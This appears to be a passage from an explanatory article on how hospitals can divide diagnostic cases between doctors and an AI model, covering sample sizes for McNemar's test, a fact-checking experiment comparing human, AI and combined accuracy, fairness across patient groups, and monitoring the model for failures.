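This is the standard formula for McNemar's test, which compares two methods on the same cases. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, a protocol for a dental trial, uses it to compare two ways of finding tooth decay. The number of patients is close to 7.85 × s / g², so halving the gain g roughly quadruples it.

| Gain | Differ on 4% of patients | Differ on 10% | Differ on 20% |
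|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,140 | 7,850 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 780 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 5 points | impossible | 310 | 630 |

The routing rule differs from the model on 80 patients, or 4%, and gains 2 points, so 2,000 patients are more than enough to confirm the gain. The fixed average differs from the model on 100 patients and is right for about 58 of them. Confirming a gain that small would take about 6,100 patients.

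For yes-or-no decisions, the department can measure s by counting how often the two rules disagree. It doesn't need to know any outcomes, because exactly one rule is right whenever they disagree. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the range that such a share can take, from the difference in accuracy up to the value for independent errors. For rules that are 87.5% and 88.5% accurate, s can be from 1% to 21%, and the number of patients needed rises with it from about 780 to 16,600. The department can start a study with a guess at s and adjust the number of patients once it has counted some disagreements.

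The version of the test matters less. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the ordinary and mid-p versions have similar power, while the exact conditional and continuity-corrected versions need noticeably more cases. The formula also assumes that patients are independent. If five doctors read all the X-rays, the result applies mainly to those five doctors.

A pilot with 200 patients could still be worthwhile. If the doctor alone was right about 12 of them, the true share of such patients would probably be between 3.5% and 10%, so there would be something to gain. If the doctor alone was never right, the share would probably be below 1.5%, and the department could skip the larger study.

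The same pilot could not show that a rule gains one percentage point. If the rule and the model differed on 10% of patients, the pilot could reliably detect only gains of about 6 points or more. It would include only about 30 patients with old fractures or plates. Perhaps only the doctor would be right on six of them and only the model on two, which is weak evidence for routing.

Trying several rules makes a small pilot more misleading. With 200 patients and 10% disagreement, a useless rule's apparent gain has a standard error of 2.2 points. The best of five such rules would appear to gain about 2.6 points on average if their chance gains were independent. The department should therefore test the rule it picks on new patients.

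### Measuring how people respond to the AI's probability

Advice is hard to plan because people may respond differently to each way of presenting the AI's output. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) propose measuring just one quantity, V(x), the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of x. The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If that is higher than V(x), the AI should decide, and otherwise the person should.

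The shape of V also determines how much of the AI's confidence to disclose. Suppose people are right 73% of the time when they see 24%, 79% when they see 81%, and about 63% when they see a figure halfway between. If the two exact figures are equally common, showing them gives an average accuracy of 76%, and replacing both with their midpoint would lower it by about 13 points. When V curves upwards like this everywhere, full disclosure is best for every case that people decide. If people made much less effort whenever the AI seemed sure, V could curve the other way, and hiding some of the AI's confidence could help.

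Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the US each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. They saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, and they could look things up. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI was right 73.3% of the time. When the AI gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time. But when it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better to copy it.

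From these results, the researchers predicted the accuracy of several policies. That September they tested them on new participants.

| Policy | Expected from the first stage | Measured in the second |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
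| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points and unaided people by 6. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they kept added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. A formula that combined people's stated probabilities with the AI's would have reached about 75.3%, hardly more than dividing the cases did.

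When people did see the AI's probability, their main mistake was overconfidence in their own information, the opposite of the radiologists' problem. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their underuse of the AI.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the AI arrived at it. Amin and colleagues object that this typically fails when the human's and the AI's information are dependent. In an extreme example from Agarwal and colleagues, the person always has the same information as the AI. If the AI shows 50% because that information is inconclusive, the person is unsure too and is right half of the time. If it shows 50% for a mix of cases in which the information settles the answer one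 way or the other, the person is certain and always right. V would therefore have to be both 50% and 100% for the same displayed probability.

The dependence was weak in the experiment, where people's and the AI's assessments correlated at only 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones. Even so, the prediction for people without the AI was 1.6 points too low, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people. The error could be larger for a doctor and a model that read the same X-ray.

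The objection is weaker against the policy that won. The study measured people's accuracy at each fully disclosed probability directly, so those results hold whatever the dependence. The assumption matters mostly for predicting how policies that hide or blur the AI's output would perform. A hospital that planned to show its doctors the exact probability could therefore still use V to decide which cases to automate. It should measure V with doctors seeing the AI's figure at the same point as they would in practice, because participants here saw the figure first, and doctors who commit to an answer before seeing it may respond differently.

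### Which patients gain

In the wrist example, routing cuts the error rate on ordinary wrists from the doctors' 14.1% to the model's 8.8%. Patients with old fractures or plates still see a doctor, so the error rate for them stays at 20%. Donahue and colleagues prove that a similar result is unavoidable in their model, where complementarity is impossible if every type of case has a lower error rate than it would with the unaided human.

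The model assumes that the combined loss on each type lies between the human's loss and the AI's, so the AI must beat the human on any type where the combination does. If the combination beats the human on every type, the AI does too, and no combination in this model can then beat the AI.

Donahue and colleagues state in their introduction that at least one group must do worse than before, but they prove only that at least one group does not do better. Under routing, for example, patients with old fractures do as well as before.

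The result depends on the assumption about the combined loss, which averages of numerical predictions can break. Every case type can then gain.

The assumption can also fail for groups that contain several case types. Suppose men and women have the same mix of wrists, and neither the doctors' accuracy nor the model's differs by sex. Routing then raises accuracy from 85% to 89.5% for both sexes, above the model's 87.5%. The theorem would limit fairness between the sexes only if the combined loss for each sex had to lie between the doctors' and the model's. A hospital should therefore check accuracy for each group of patients it cares about, rather than assume that combining judgments must make some group worse off.

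Donahue and colleagues also study the *loss gap*, the difference between a party's highest and lowest loss on any case type. When the AI is better on average, a complementary combination requires

(A − C) + (H − A) × mean of w < AI's loss gap + human's loss gap

where w is the human's weight. The left side equals the covariance in the condition for complementarity, so the bound follows from the need for losses that vary. It is a loose bound. In the earlier medical example with large differences, the left side is 0.175 and the gaps add up to 1.4. A standard inequality for covariances (Grüss's inequality) gives a stronger bound, in which the gaps must add up to at least four times the left side, or 0.7 here.

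The gap between the highest and lowest loss across types can be wider for the combination than for either the human or the AI alone. In one of Donahue and colleagues' examples, three equally common types have human losses of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.15, AI losses of 0.85, 0.02 and 0.45, and combined losses of 0.895, 0.05 and 0.255. The combination has a lower average loss than either, but its gap is 0.845, compared with 0.80 for the human and 0.83 for the AI. They prove that the combination can't have the widest gap if either the human or the AI is at least as good as the other on the type with the highest combined loss, and the other is at least as good on the type with the lowest.

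Routing the wrist cases satisfies that condition, but the guarantee is weak because it compares the combination with the party that has the larger gap, here the model at 24.5 points. Routing produces a gap of 11.2 points, about twice the doctors' original 5.9, because ordinary patients benefited and the others did not.

### Keeping the rule up to date

Suppose the company updates the model, and the new version correctly judges 95% of ordinary wrists and 85% of those with old fractures or plates. If the department keeps its routing rule, the number of patients judged correctly rises from 1,790 to 1,855 out of 2,000. But the new model alone would get 1,870 right, because it is now better than the doctors on the patients the rule sends to them. The department will notice this only if it keeps comparing the combination with the model alone and the doctors alone.

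Updating the AI can make a team perform worse. Amin and colleagues cite 2019 work by Bansal and others in which more accurate versions of an AI could hurt the team's performance. They attribute this to people relying on the AI too much.

Routing also removes some of the evidence needed to check it. The model can process every X-ray in the background, so the department still gets both answers for patients who see a doctor. But doctors no longer judge ordinary wrists, so the department won't find out if they get better or worse at judging them. It could send a random 5% of ordinary patients to a doctor as well as the model. With 17,000 such patients a year, that would provide 850 cases judged by both.

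Those records would also show whether the doctors are losing skill. Berger and colleagues warn that relying on AI advice may weaken people's ability to decide without it. Routing carries a similar risk, since these doctors would judge only about a fifth as many wrists as before. People can also start putting in less effort, much sooner than they lose skill. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true, although the information they gathered was only slightly less accurate.

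The best weight to give a human's judgment also shrinks as the AI improves. In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues kept their 2024 measurements of people and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model that could search the web.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Share of cases best left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
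| Gain over the AI alone from the best division | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Accuracy if people decide every case with the AI's output | 74.1% | 83.0% |

The remaining gain may be even smaller. Statements that leave a better model unsure are probably harder for people too, but the calculation assumes people do as well on them as they did on the ones that left GPT-4o unsure. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

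A gain this small would be hard to confirm. If the combined system and the AI disagreed on 5% of cases, detecting a gain of 0.4 percentage points would take about 24,500 cases. As the human's contribution shrank, a hospital would usually lose the ability to measure it well before it reached zero.

### Other reasons to keep a human

A hospital might keep a doctor involved because someone has to be accountable for the decision. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable, and that the European AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. Ferrario and colleagues likewise describe advice as an arrangement that keeps people accountable for the final decision.

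These reasons don't depend on complementarity, but acting on them can lower accuracy. Having people decide every fact-checking case would be slightly more accurate than the AI alone with GPT-4o, but 3.4 points less accurate with Sol. In the wrist example, requiring a doctor to make every decision with the model's advice would lower accuracy by an estimated 2.8 points compared with routing. A hospital may reasonably accept that loss for the sake of accountability, but it should acknowledge the loss and not justify the arrangement on grounds of accuracy.

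People can also be kept in the loop to notice when the AI fails. Suppose a new scanner makes the model miss many fractures. The 2,000 records include no such failure, so we can't use them to estimate how much a doctor would help when one happens. Even if the best weight on the doctor's judgment were zero for every ordinary wrist, it would still be worth having doctors check some of them.

Small samples can reliably detect large failures. Suppose the department establishes the true outcome for 50 ordinary wrists each week and raises an alarm if the model was wrong about ten or more. At the normal error rate of 8.8%, it would raise a false alarm in about 1% of weeks. If the error rate jumped to 30%, the alarm would go off in the first week 96% of the time.

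Showing people the AI's output is a less dependable way to catch its errors. Xu and colleagues gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on tasks where the model's suggestions were right, but by only 5.3 points where they were wrong, which was not significant. Another method split each question into parts and gave people the parts the model was unsure about, but it produced no gain on any of three deception-detection tests. A person whose job is to catch the AI's failures therefore needs to be tested separately, for instance on cases where the hospital has planted known errors.
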